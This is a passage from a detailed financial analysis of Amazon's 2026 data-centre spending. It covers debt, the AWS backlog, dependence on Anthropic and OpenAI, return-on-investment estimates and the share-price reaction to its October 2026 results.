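| Shareholders' equity | 441.9 | 613.6 | +39% |

Debt rose from 1.6 times yearly operating cash flow to 1.8 times. Debt minus cash rose from 0.9 times to 1.4 times. New bonds account for about $41 billion of the $65.3 billion increase in debt. The rest is probably mostly new leases, with perhaps some short-term borrowing and exchange-rate changes.

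Debt fell relative to shareholders' equity, from 53% to 49%, as equity grew by $171.7 billion in six months. Amazon's net income accounted for $83.3 billion of that growth, much of it from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. Most of the rest probably also came from higher valuations of its investments, which accounting rules sometimes add to equity without counting them as income. These gains don't provide cash to pay interest, and a slump in AI would hurt both the value of the Anthropic stake and the demand for Amazon's data centers.

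Amazon's debt payments through 2030 are small compared with the $168.3 billion its operations generate in a single year. At the end of 2025, it owed bondholders $34.7 billion in principal and interest over the five years to 2030. Debt sold in 2026 adds interest and about $33 billion of principal due by the end of 2030, including $13 billion for the convertible but excluding the Canadian notes.

Amazon could also repay its debt quickly if it stopped expanding. Without expansion, it might have had about $86 billion left over in the year to June 2026, and at that rate it could repay everything it owes, including leases, in about three and a half years. But a company would probably stop expanding only if demand were weaker than expected, and it would then have less cash coming in.

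The more realistic concern is how much Amazon will need to borrow if it keeps expanding. The next table shows how far operating cash would fall short of capital spending in 2027 at three levels of spending: 20% above the $220 billion planned for 2026, four quarters at the third-quarter pace, and 56% above the 2026 plan. The 56% matches the increase over 2025 spending in Amazon's first forecast for 2026.

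| Capital spending in 2027 | Shortfall if operating cash stays at $168bn | Shortfall if operating cash grows 29% to $217bn |
|---|---|---|
| $264bn | $96bn | $47bn |
| $304bn | $136bn | $87bn |
| $343bn | $175bn | $126bn |

Even if operating cash grew another 29% in a year, Amazon would face a larger shortfall than its latest one in all three cases. In the last case, it would need about as much as it raised from all its bond sales between November 2025 and December 2026, before buying any more stakes. It also starts with less cash than it had in March. Borrowing another $126 billion at 5.3%, the July rate for ten-year borrowing, would add $6.7 billion a year in interest, which Amazon could easily pay from its current profits. Finding buyers for that many bonds at that rate may be harder, because bond orders have declined since November 2025 and other cloud companies are selling bonds too.

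## Return on investment and the case that the spending will pay

Amazon paid 5.30% a year on the ten-year notes it sold in July, and its shareholders expect to earn more than its lenders do. The new data centers therefore have to return well above 5.30% for the spending to make sense. Andy Jassy argues that they will. He set out his case in his 2026 letter to shareholders and on the July and October earnings calls, and it comes down to five claims:

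1. Customers want more computing capacity than AWS can supply.
2. They have signed contracts for much of it.
3. They can afford to pay.
4. The capacity earns more than it costs, helped by chips that Amazon designs itself.
5. Cash goes out first and comes back later, as it did in the early years of AWS.

### Sold-out capacity

In a podcast released on 23 October, Jassy said that AWS had sold out its 2026 capacity. Customers had committed to most of the larger blocks planned for 2027 and booked a sizable part of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s $220 Billion 2026 Spending Plan Still Leaves AWS Demand Unmet* (2026). AWS holds back some capacity for customers who rent without a contract. Six days later, he said he could see large deals stretching into 2029, Millward reports.

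A shortage can make demand look larger than it is. Customers who fear missing out may reserve more than they need, or reserve with several cloud companies at once, and then cut back when supply catches up. In a possible example from Jassy's letter, two large customers each asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, its general-purpose processor, and Amazon turned both down. Jassy presents the requests as proof of demand, but the customers may also have been trying to keep the capacity from others.

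Rising prices are better evidence of a real shortage than waiting lists are. AWS has been selling short-term use of its previous generation of Trainium chips for more than it charged in the first half of the year, according to 鲍. Hoarding can push prices up too, but customers have less reason to hoard when they must pay for what they reserve. The shortage in 2026 therefore looks real, but these prices are much weaker evidence of a shortage in 2029, when AWS and its competitors will have opened the data centers they are building now.

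Jassy compares demand for AI to a barbell in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call. At one end, AI laboratories and a few very successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, use enormous amounts of computing. At the other end, companies use AI to save money on tasks like customer service and fraud detection. The middle is the software that companies already run every day, most of which makes little use of AI. Jassy expects the middle to become the largest source of demand, but he says he doesn't know whether it will grow as steeply as demand from the laboratories has.

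Amazon has some protection if demand falls short. It buys servers only a few months before using them, and CEO Andy Jassy said, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital." If AWS divides its capital spending as Alphabet does, about two thirds goes to servers and networking equipment. Buildings are the greater risk, because Amazon starts paying for them about two years before they can hold any servers. When an analyst asked in July whether spending on buildings could slow in 2027, Jassy replied that customers had already reserved most of that year's capacity and quite a bit of 2028's.

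### A $578 billion backlog

Backlog is revenue that customers have committed to by contract but AWS has not yet earned. It reached $578 billion at the end of September, according to 鲍, up from $496 billion in June. An analyst on the July call said the June figure was 2.5 times that of September 2025, which implies a backlog of about $200 billion then.

The backlog's increase of $82 billion in three months understates the value of new contracts, because AWS also turned part of the old backlog into revenue during the quarter. If all $46.0 billion of its third-quarter sales came from the backlog, customers signed $128 billion of new contracts. Some customers rent without a contract, so the true figure lies between $82 billion and $128 billion.

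The backlog would last a little over three years at the third quarter's pace of sales, and less time at the pace Jassy forecasts. If AWS sales grow 40% in the last quarter of 2026 and in each of the next two years, they will be about $176 billion in 2026, $246 billion in 2027 and $344 billion in 2028. Sales for 2027 and 2028 would total $590 billion, about as much as the whole backlog. But some of the contracts in the backlog run well into the 2030s, so AWS would still need to get much of that $590 billion from new contracts and from customers without contracts.

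Jassy wrote in the letter that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion "on a hunch". He said AWS already had customer commitments for a substantial portion of its share of that money, but he did not define "substantial".

Two customers account for a large part of the backlog. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS from May 2026 to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In his letter, Jassy puts a recent commitment by OpenAI at over $100 billion. Amazon and OpenAI announced that eight-year contract in February 2026 as an expansion of a $38 billion agreement from November 2025. Amazon also agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion.

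| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to AWS | at least $110bn | about $138bn |
| Amazon's investment so far | about $18bn | $15bn at the start |
| Further investment Amazon may make | up to $15bn | up to $35bn |
| Amazon's maximum investment as a share of the commitment | 30% | 36% |

Together the two commitments come to $248 billion, or 43% of the backlog. Counting only the newer OpenAI contract lowers the combined share to 36%. Both percentages are approximate because each company has already used some of what it agreed to buy. OpenAI's share could also be larger, since Amazon listed it in October among customers that had signed new AWS agreements but didn't give an amount.

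In October, Jassy described the backlog as diversified, which is partly right. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, it would still be about $330 billion, well above AWS's total backlog of about $200 billion a year earlier. But the two companies could account for up to two thirds of the growth since then, so the backlog has become more dependent on them.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

A contract's value depends on whether the customer can pay, and Jassy cites the laboratories' fast growth as evidence that they can. In his letter, he put the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $30 billion each. Anthropic's has since risen to about $65 billion, with quarterly revenue of more than $11.5 billion, according to Webull.

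Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS are $11 billion a year, or 17% of $65 billion. That looks affordable on its own, but Anthropic must also pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, on top of the $110.0 billion for Amazon (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Including other suppliers, such as SpaceXAI, Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion.

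If Anthropic paid that total evenly over ten years, it would owe $39 billion a year, or 60% of its current annualized revenue. That would leave $26 billion for staff, research and everything else. Some of the contracts may be shorter than Amazon's, which would raise the yearly bill.

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would put heavy pressure on its margins. If the payments are spread evenly, as above, a 40% fall in revenue from the $65 billion pace would leave only enough to pay the computing bills.

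Anthropic can also pay with investors' money. It has raised about $133 billion, most recently at a valuation of $965 billion, and is preparing to list its shares. That money would cover a temporary shortfall but is less dependable in a lasting slump, because investors would probably become reluctant at about the same time as customers.

If Anthropic ran into trouble in 2029, the damage to Amazon would depend on how much capacity Amazon had already built. Sean explains that Anthropic owes money only as its suppliers deliver capacity. Amazon would lose future revenue, but it could also stop buying servers for Anthropic. It would have to find other tenants for the buildings and the servers already installed.

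Finding customers to rent Trainium chips should be easier than it was a year ago. Most AI developers write their programs with PyTorch, a free software toolkit, and Amazon has released software that lets them run PyTorch programs on Trainium without changing the code. Uber and Pinterest already use the chips. But anything that made Anthropic unable to pay would probably have weakened demand for AI chips in general, and Amazon would have to accept lower prices.

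Amazon is also exposed to Anthropic because AWS resells Anthropic's Claude models to companies through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If companies bought less Claude, AWS could lose Bedrock sales just as Anthropic found it harder to pay for its servers.

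### Circular financing

Critics of the AI boom say some of its revenue is circular. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the spending as growth. Demand then looks stronger than it would if the customer had to rely on outside money.

If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it all on AWS, Amazon's sales rise by $10 billion and, at AWS's current margin, its operating income rises by $3.9 billion. Free cash flow also improves, because it excludes the purchase of the stake. But no money has come in from outside, and Amazon has had to pay for the power, staff and servers. In return, Amazon owns more of Anthropic, though the added stake may or may not turn out to be worth $10 billion.

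Some of Amazon's terms for financing Anthropic tie the money closely to Amazon's own sales. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a credit facility in Amazon's filings that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering computing capacity. Anthropic's access to credit therefore grows with the amount of AWS capacity it has to pay for. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares.

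The size of the investments allows a rough test of the charge. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2025 and has invested about $10 billion since. That $10 billion and the first $15 billion for OpenAI total about $25 billion. If both laboratories had spent all of that on AWS within a year, it would have accounted for 16% of AWS's sales over the twelve months to September.

The same $25 billion is larger relative to AWS's growth. AWS's quarterly sales rose by about $13 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, or $52 billion at a yearly rate, so in the extreme case Amazon's own money could account for nearly half of the increase. The real share is probably much smaller, because the laboratories also pay staff and other suppliers, and both have a lot of other money. Amazon has supplied at most 14% of the $133 billion that Anthropic has raised.

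Amazon's investments can cover no more than about a third of what Anthropic and OpenAI owe it over their full contracts. The rest has to come from their customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue of more than $11.5 billion in a single quarter already exceeds its minimum payment to AWS for an average year, and much of that revenue comes from businesses that Amazon does not finance. The criticism that Amazon is funding its own demand is therefore fair for part of the money, but it can't account for most of the demand. It applies more strongly to OpenAI, because Amazon may invest more there relative to the size of the contract.

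Circularity also affects how much Amazon appears to earn from its stakes. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $74.2 billion at the end of March and recorded a $16.8 billion gain in the first quarter. That value was based on a February funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Scaling the holding to Anthropic's later valuation of $965 billion would give about $188 billion, though Anthropic has since reduced Amazon's portion by issuing shares to other investors. These gains depend on what investors expect Anthropic to earn, and they should not count as a return on data centers.

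### What a server earns

Jassy gave his fullest explanation of data center economics in July. Servers and networking equipment take a little under three years, on average, to earn back their cost. Most new AI contracts run for at least five years, so customers have agreed to keep paying after the equipment breaks even. A building lasts 30 years or more, long enough for five or six generations of servers, so Amazon doesn't have to pay for a new building each time it replaces the servers.

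Jassy did not say whether the three-year break-even counts only the servers or also a share of the building, and the return depends heavily on which he meant. The next table assumes that servers bring in a third of their cost in cash each year, after running costs, and that later generations of servers cost and earn the same as the first. Where the table includes a building, it assumes that the building makes up 35% of the total outlay, Alphabet's proportion for data centers, and that Amazon pays for it two years before it opens. All returns are before tax.

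| Years each server is in use | Yearly return on servers alone | With a building used for one generation | With a building used for about 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | loss | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 6 | 24% | 7% | 12% |

If the break-even figure already includes the building, a five-year server earns 20% a year. If it doesn't, the return is 10%, and only if Amazon keeps the building full for three decades. A building that lost its tenants after one generation of servers would earn almost nothing. The case for the spending therefore depends on demand long after the current contracts end.

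Rising costs could also reduce the return. Jassy said in July that prices in signed contracts stay fixed until the contracts end, so only new contracts can reflect higher memory prices. If the cost of a five-year server rose by 10% after AWS had agreed a price with a customer, the 20% return would fall to about 16%. Amazon buys servers shortly before use, so it faces this risk on contracts for capacity in 2027 and 2028 unless it has already fixed the price of the parts.

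Amazon's own chips should improve the return. Jassy says in his letter that running AI models on Trainium will, at scale, give AWS an operating margin several percentage points higher than running them on other companies' chips. That advantage is still small in dollars. AWS's AI revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $25 billion by July, and four percentage points of that would be about $1 billion. The expected savings on capital spending matter far more to the return, and Jassy puts them at tens of billions of dollars a year.

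Jassy also says AWS benefits from owning its data centers or leasing them long term. In October he said that a cloud company relying on neoclouds, specialist firms that rent out AI chips, has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one that leases data centers long term. A gap that wide would cut AWS's margin from 38.6% to about 4%. The estimate is Jassy's own, and he was criticising the practice, but a lower margin is plausible because a neocloud's price has to cover its profit and borrowing costs.

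Amazon doesn't publish the profit AWS makes on AI, which would be the most direct evidence of a return. Jassy said in October that AI margins were "rapidly improving" and well ahead of the older cloud business's margins at a similar stage. That is a modest standard, because the older business had years of low volume in which to improve.

AWS's overall margin doesn't show how profitable AI is, because AI was only about 15% of its sales in the second quarter. That quarter's 39.4% margin could have come from 20% on AI and 43% on everything else, or from about 39% on both. AI revenue is growing faster than the rest, so its margin will affect the total more each year.

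AI revenue alone understates the return on the spending, however, because training and running AI systems also uses ordinary processors, storage and databases, which AWS counts as part of its older business. Annualized AI revenue rose from more than $15 billion in the first quarter to more than $25 billion in the second, while annualized revenue for AWS as a whole rose by about $19 billion. Direct AI sales therefore account for roughly half of the increase, and AI probably led to some of the rest.

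### When the outflow would reverse

Jassy expects free cash flow to recover once revenue grows by more than capital spending. In a simple model of this, each $100 of servers again brings in $33 a year for five years, starting a year after purchase, and spending on new servers grows at a steady rate.

| Yearly growth in spending | Cash from earlier purchases for every $100 spent now | Surplus or shortfall |
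|---|---|---|
| none | $167 | +$67 |
| 10% | $126 | +$26 |
| 20% | $100 | about zero |
| 40% | $68 | −$32 |
| 71% | $44 | −$56 |

Every row describes the same profitable servers, which earn 20% a year. Their cash flow is positive only if spending grows by less than 20% a year. Amazon plans to increase spending by 71% in 2026, and at that rate the cash from earlier purchases would cover less than half the cost of new ones. Amazon as a whole covers 80% of its purchases because it also has cash coming in from its shops, advertising and older cloud services.

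A good investment can produce a cash outflow while the business is expanding quickly, as with Bezos's transport company. Jassy also expects AWS's sales and Amazon's capital spending to keep rising fast, which would delay the recovery in free cash flow. To grow in 2029, Amazon would have to start paying for more buildings in 2027. On the July call, he said only that revenue growth would overtake growth in spending "at some point".

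He acknowledged in July that demand had built up more gradually in the early years of AWS. Three years after its commercial launch, AWS had annualized revenue of $58 million, compared with more than $15 billion for its AI business three years into the AI boom. If demand lasts, this faster growth should help Amazon recover its spending sooner. But AWS could learn from small mistakes in its early years, and Amazon now has to commit tens of billions of dollars to buildings before it knows how many of the current uses of AI will last.

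Amazon could turn its free cash flow positive sooner by growing more slowly. In the model, cutting spending growth from 40% to 10% eventually turns a shortfall of $32 into a surplus of $26. Jassy rejects that option, writing in the letter that Amazon was "not going to be conservative", because he thinks losing its lead would hurt the company more than a few years of cash outflow. Whether he's right depends partly on how hard it is for customers to switch clouds later. Customers tend to run AI close to their other data and programs, which favours the cloud provider that already hosts that data and those programs, but it also means that AWS could probably lose some AI business without losing those customers.

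### AWS at 40% growth and at $1 trillion

Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue in five to ten years, D'Innocenzio reports. In July, Jassy had said $1 trillion was possible "in time" but had given no date.

The 2027 forecast agrees well with Amazon's building plans. AWS intends to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. Its revenue was running at $142 billion a year in the last quarter of 2025, and two years of 40% growth would take that to $278 billion, slightly less than double. AWS can therefore meet the forecast if each unit of power brings in the same revenue as before. Jassy said in July that construction was on schedule.

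For 2028, AWS would need about another 40% more capacity, or more revenue from each unit of power. It has sold part of that year's capacity, but Amazon has not published a power target beyond 2027. Electricity connections, chip supply or construction could limit growth even if customers want more capacity.

Growth of 40% would continue a recent trend, since AWS's growth rate has risen for six quarters in a row, to 39.3%. But percentage growth becomes harder to sustain as a business gets larger. To grow 40% a year from its current run rate of $184 billion, AWS would have to add $74 billion in the first year and $103 billion in the second.

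The two ends of the range for $1 trillion are very different forecasts.

| Time to reach $1 trillion | Growth needed every year from now | Growth needed after two years at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 41% |
| 10 years | 18% | 14% |

To reach $1 trillion in five years, AWS would have to sustain its current growth rate, the fastest in nearly five years, until it was more than five times its present size. It would have to add more than $280 billion of revenue in the fifth year alone. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years is much more plausible, because it would require average growth below the 24% AWS achieved in the last quarter of 2025, before the latest acceleration.

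The ten-year version would still require a great deal of capital. At the end of March, AWS had $223 billion of property and equipment, after depreciation, and annualized revenue of about $150 billion. At the same ratio, the extra $816 billion of revenue would require about $1.2 trillion of additional assets, besides replacements for those that wear out. That is $120 billion a year over ten years, or $240 billion a year over five. Cheaper chips would lower the figure, and a growing proportion of AI servers could raise it.

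Jassy supports the long-term forecast by noting that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises. He expects most of it to move to the cloud over 10 to 20 years. If the move takes 20 years, it would come too late to bring in a trillion dollars of revenue by 2036, and AI would have to provide more of the growth.

### A rough return on the spending

Return on invested capital is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money tied up in the business. Amazon does not report it for AWS, but published figures allow an estimate. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS had operating income of about $14.2 billion, or $57 billion annualized. Dividing that by AWS's $223 billion of property and equipment gives a return of about 25% before tax, or 19% assuming a 25% tax rate. This estimate leaves out leased data centers, which would lower the return, and includes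 unfinished ones, which lower it for now.

The 25% average includes the profitable older business, so it's more useful to judge the recent spending by comparing the increase in profit with the money spent to produce it. AWS's operating income was $6.4 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or about $26 billion at an annual rate. Amazon as a whole spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2025. An extra $26 billion a year on that spending is a return of 22% before tax.

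This calculation is crude, mainly because it compares one business's profit with the whole company's spending over a period chosen for convenience. Changing either the comparison or the period would change the result substantially.

| Extra yearly profit at AWS | Spending compared with it | Return before tax |
|---|---|---|
| $25.6bn | Amazon's total, year to September 2025: $115.9bn | 22% |
| $25.6bn | 82% of that total: $95bn | 27% |
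| $25.6bn | 65% of that total: $75bn | 34% |
| $25.6bn | Amazon's total, year to March 2026: $147.3bn | 17% |
| $25.6bn | Amazon's total, year to September 2026: $210.7bn | 12% |
| $18.4bn | Amazon's total, year to September 2025: $115.9bn | 16% |

Amazon also bought warehouses, robots and satellites, so the total overstates what AWS received. The 65% and 82% estimates of AWS's share are based on 2026 figures, and its share in 2025 may have been different.

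The lag between spending and profit is harder to account for. AWS buys servers only a few months before it uses them, so some of the extra profit in the third quarter of 2026 came from equipment it bought after September 2025. Using a later year of spending includes that equipment, but it also includes buildings that have not yet opened. The 12% in the fifth row is almost certainly too low because much of the latest year's spending had not begun to earn anything.

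The last row adjusts for the $1.8 billion of severance pay that lowered Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025. AWS bore some of that cost. If it had borne all of it, its underlying profit would have risen by only $4.6 billion a quarter. The actual effect on AWS must be smaller, because the consumer business also cut jobs.

The table omits other distortions. AWS earned some of the extra profit by running existing servers more efficiently and some from leased buildings, which do not count as capital spending. Both make the return on new equipment look too high. Some of the spending only replaced worn-out equipment and added no profit, which makes the return look too low. The estimate also depends on how long Amazon assumes its servers will remain useful.

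### What return would be enough

An investment pays if it earns more than the cost of capital, the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. Amazon's borrowing costs about 5.3% a year, or 4% after the tax it saves by deducting interest. No contract sets the return that shareholders require, so it has to be estimated. If they want 10% a year, a common assumption for a large American company, Amazon's cost of capital is about 9.4%. This average is close to the shareholders' 10% because, at the share price of 1 December, Amazon's shares are worth nearly ten times its debt.

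A 9.4% return after tax equals about 12.5% before tax. The rough estimate of 22% and most of its variations are comfortably above that. Only the comparison with the latest year's spending falls slightly short, and that spending includes the most unfinished capacity.

The arithmetic for servers is less reassuring because it depends on whether Jassy's three-year break-even includes the building. If it does, a five-year server easily passes the 12.5% test, but if the building is extra, the server returns 10% and fails. AWS's average return of about 25% is more consistent with the building being included, but most of that return comes from services other than AI. Amazon could settle much of the argument by stating what its break-even figure includes.

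AWS's likely share of the 2026 spending is $145 billion to $180 billion. At the same 12.5%, that share has to add about $18 billion to $23 billion a year to operating income, after depreciation, to cover the cost of capital.

| AWS operating margin on the new sales | Extra yearly sales needed | Growth from the $184bn run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 38.6%, as in the third quarter | $47bn to $58bn | 26% to 32% |
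| 30% | $60bn to $75bn | 33% to 41% |
| 20% | $91bn to $113bn | 49% to 61% |

At the current margin, one year of the growth Jassy forecasts would be more than enough to meet the target. At a 30% margin it would be about enough, and at 20% it would fall short. The target is somewhat too high, because part of the money replaces old equipment and doesn't need to add any profit. But AWS would have to keep the extra sales for as long as the assets last, and the larger spending planned for 2027 will require a further increase in sales.

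## Share price and how investors reacted

Amazon's shares fell about 7% in the hours after it published its results on 29 October 2026. They closed the next day 1.4% below their price before the results, and by 1 December they were 7.7% above that price. The share price depends largely on how much investors expect the new data centers to earn, and those earnings won't be measurable for years.

### After-hours, intraday and closing prices

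US exchanges hold their regular session from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern time. Prices during the session are called intraday prices, and the last one is the close. After-hours electronic trading continues until 8 p.m. with far fewer buyers and sellers, so a few large orders can move the price a lot. Amazon publishes its results after 4 p.m., so the first reaction appears in after-hours prices.

| Date in 2026 | Kind of price | Price | Change |
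|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Close, a record | $284.02 | |
| 28 October | Close | about $254.70 | |
| 29 October | Close, before the results | $243.79 | −4.3% |
| 29 October, evening | After hours | about $226 | −7.2% |
| 30 October, 9:35 a.m. | Intraday | about $233 | −4.4% |
| 30 October | Close | $240.35 | −1.4% |
| 2 November, early | Intraday | $247.44 | +2.95% |
| 4 November, morning | Intraday | $269.36 | +7% |
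| 5 November, 11 a.m. | Intraday | $256.61 | −5.55% |
| 9 November, morning | Intraday | $269.47 | +4% |
| 30 November | Close | $258.74 | +1.8% |
| 1 December | Close | $262.48 | +1.4% |

Each change is measured from the latest close before it, except the one on 5 November, which is measured from that morning's opening price of $271.68. *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락* (정, 2026) gives the close before the results, and *Amazon Won November Among the Magnificent 7 Stocks. Nvidia Lost 25%* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the closes of 3 August, 30 October and 30 November.

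Reports of the after-hours fall range from 5% to 12%. Herrera reports an initial fall of 5%, and Frazer (2026), in Sharesify's *Amazon Q3 earnings*, reports a fall of 7.2% based on a later price. The 12% figure in 财联社's *亚马逊，盘后大跌* (2026) probably includes the drop during that day's regular session, because $226 is 11% below the close of 28 October.

The early November figures also depend on the time of day. *Amazon Rallies 7%, Apple and Microsoft Climb 5%* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Amazon was up 7% on the morning of 4 November. A summary on the page of 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon Drops 5.5%, Erasing Around $155 Billion in One Session* (2026) gives a rise of 6.1% for the day, which implies a close of about $267. The 5.5% drop in that headline was reported only an hour and a half into the session, and the fall from the previous close was about 4%.

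These swings were unusually large for Amazon, whose shares had moved by more than 5% on only four days in the previous year, according to StockStory's *Why Amazon (AMZN) stock is up today* (2026). The October results came late in a three-month decline, in which the shares lost between 3.5% and 4.4% each month. The shares had gained 13.95% in July, before the decline, and gained 7.65% in November.

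### How much the rebound recovered

Amazon's shares rose $7.09 shortly after the market opened on Monday 2 November, the second trading day after the results, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Stock Rebounds Nearly 3% After Post-Earnings Selloff* (2026). How much of the earlier fall this recovered depends on which price is used as the starting point.

| Fall to the 30 October close, starting from | Size of the fall | Share recovered early on 2 November |
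|---|---|---|
| Close of 29 October, just before the results | $3.44 | 206% |
| Close of 28 October | about $14.40 | 49% |
| Record close of 3 August | $43.67 | 16% |

Amazon's shares lost $17.64 in after-hours trading on Thursday but regained $14.20 of that by Friday's close, so anyone who sold at $226 on Thursday evening did worse than someone who waited a day. The rebound that followed was twice the remaining loss, measured from the last close before the results.

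The 49% figure better measures how investors' view of Amazon changed that week because it includes Thursday's regular session, when the shares fell $11 before Amazon reported.

### Subtracting the market's move

An event study is a method for estimating how much a piece of news moved a company's share price. It compares the actual change with the change to be expected from the rest of the market that day, and treats the difference as the effect of the news:

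Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Expected return = α + β × market return

A return here is a percentage change in price. Beta (β) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and alpha (α) is its average daily return when the market is flat, which is close to zero. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of prices before the event. If a share with a beta of 1.5 falls 4% on a day when the market falls 2%, its expected return is −3% and its abnormal return is −1 percentage point.

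The simplest version sets alpha to zero and beta to one, so it only subtracts the market's return. Figures for three moments on 30 October come from AP's *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens and drowns out strength elsewhere* (2026), KSL's *Wall Street drops to its worst day since June* and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, and the Nasdaq Composite is weighted more heavily towards technology.

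| 30 October | Amazon | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Amazon less S&P 500 | Amazon less Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:35 a.m. | −4.4% | −1.3% | −2.5% | −3.1 points | −1.9 points |
| 3:05 p.m. | −1.9% | −2.3% | −3.5% | +0.4 points | +1.6 points |
| Close | −1.41% | −1.82% | −2.86% | +0.41 points | +1.45 points |

Amazon's shares started the day well behind the market and finished slightly ahead of it. Assuming a beta of 1.3, which is plausible, the abnormal return at the close would be +0.96 percentage points. These closing figures are small enough to be noise, since a single share often moves about a percentage point against the market on a day without news.

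Amazon's relative performance depends on the benchmark, because the market's fall was uneven. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.24%, but six of the index's 11 sectors rose. Amazon fell 2.8 points less than the technology sector but more than a typical company, which hardly moved. Neither comparison is clearly right, because index compilers class Amazon as a consumer company but it earns most of its operating income from AWS.

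Amazon's own news may also have lowered the benchmark, the S&P 500. Xinhua attributed the market's fall partly to the reports from Amazon and Alphabet. If Amazon's results caused half of the index's 1.82% decline, only the other half should be subtracted from Amazon's return, which makes the abnormal return −0.5 percentage points. Even with no adjustment for the market, the effect by the close was a loss of 1.4%, far smaller than the after-hours drop.

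Amazon fell 4.3% in Thursday's regular session, before the results were out, while the S&P 500 fell by less than 0.5%, an abnormal return of nearly −4 percentage points. The Nasdaq fell 1.57%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Nasdaq Leads the Selling* (2026), so Amazon trailed that index by 2.7 points. Over Thursday and Friday together, Amazon lagged the S&P 500 by about 3.5 points and the Nasdaq by about 1.3. If investors had already marked the shares down in expectation of bad news, one would expect a small reaction on Friday.

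The method is less exact for Monday's rebound because reports of the 2.95% rise do not give the market's gain at the same moment. If the market was up 1%, the abnormal return was about +2 points, and if it was up 2%, about +1. With a beta of 1.3, a market gain of 2.3% would explain the whole rise. CNBC presenter Jim Cramer said that evening that Amazon had risen without any company news, according to 24/7 Wall St. The rebound is therefore poor evidence that investors had changed their minds about the results.

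### What else moved the shares

Amazon's shares most likely fell on 29 October because of Alphabet's results, published late the day before. Alphabet reported weaker growth than analysts expected and a larger cash outflow than in the spring. Its shares fell more than 12%, their worst day on record, according to Altoona Mirror's *Tech stock sell-off deepens as S&P 500 takes a tumble* (2026). Like Alphabet, Amazon sells cloud services and advertising and is building data centers, so investors had reason to expect similar news from it. Amazon later reported weak advertising and a larger cash outflow.

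Intel fell 28.6% on 30 October, its worst drop since 1974, after it forecast poor profits and linked them to weak demand for personal computers. That has little to do with Amazon, which buys processors and doesn't depend on PC sales. But Intel's fall pulled down the indexes, which makes Amazon's abnormal return that day look better than it otherwise would.

On 2 November, oil prices fell sharply on hopes of talks between the United States and Iran. Brent crude, the international benchmark, had closed at $117.64 a barrel the Friday before. Cheaper oil lowers Amazon's delivery costs and reduces inflation, which lets interest rates fall. Cramer thought lower long-term rates had lifted Amazon that day along with Costco, Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, which have very different businesses.

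The US midterm elections on 3 November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. StockStory attributes the jump in Amazon's shares on 4 November to less political uncertainty, lower government bond yields and investors' bets that politicians would restrict new data centers. Restrictions would slow Amazon's spending and make its existing sites more valuable. Hiring in October had also beaten forecasts, which helps a retailer. Nvidia, which sells chips for new data centers, fell 6.5% that day.

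Nobody has offered a convincing reason for the fall on the morning of 5 November, though AI shares generally had a bad week. On 9 November, JPMorgan recommended Amazon as a top AI investment, and Amazon's shares rose 4%. The Nasdaq was up more than 2% that morning, so the recommendation can explain at most about two percentage points of Amazon's rise. Ehsan found no confirmed explanation for the November gain as a whole.

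### Whether spending caused the fall

News reports gave different reasons for the fall in Amazon's shares after the results. Herrera cited AI spending and weak advertising. 财联社 added slow growth in online sales and a cautious holiday forecast. The Swiss bank UBS blamed disappointing sales, according to dpa-AFX's *UBS stuft AMAZON COM INC auf 'Buy'* (2026).

Altoona Mirror, KSL and AP also misreported the spending, saying that Amazon had spent $94.8 billion on property and equipment over the year. That was the increase from the year before, as 金融界's *AWS连续六季加速，亚马逊却遭抛售* (2026) says. The net total was $210.7 billion, more than twice the figure they reported.

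Higher spending by itself does not seem to have made investors sell Amazon's shares. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion, and the shares rose more than 9% after hours, as D'Innocenzio reported at the time. The shares fell in October, although Amazon left the plan unchanged.

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after hours | up more than 9% | down 5% to 7% |
| Capital spending plan for 2026 | raised to $220bn, against $206.1bn expected | unchanged at $220bn |
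| Capital spending in the quarter | $53.1bn | $75.9bn, far above forecasts |
| Free cash flow, twelve months | −$7.6bn | −$42.4bn |
| Sales | $200.6bn, against $197.0bn expected | $201.9bn, against $202.2bn expected |
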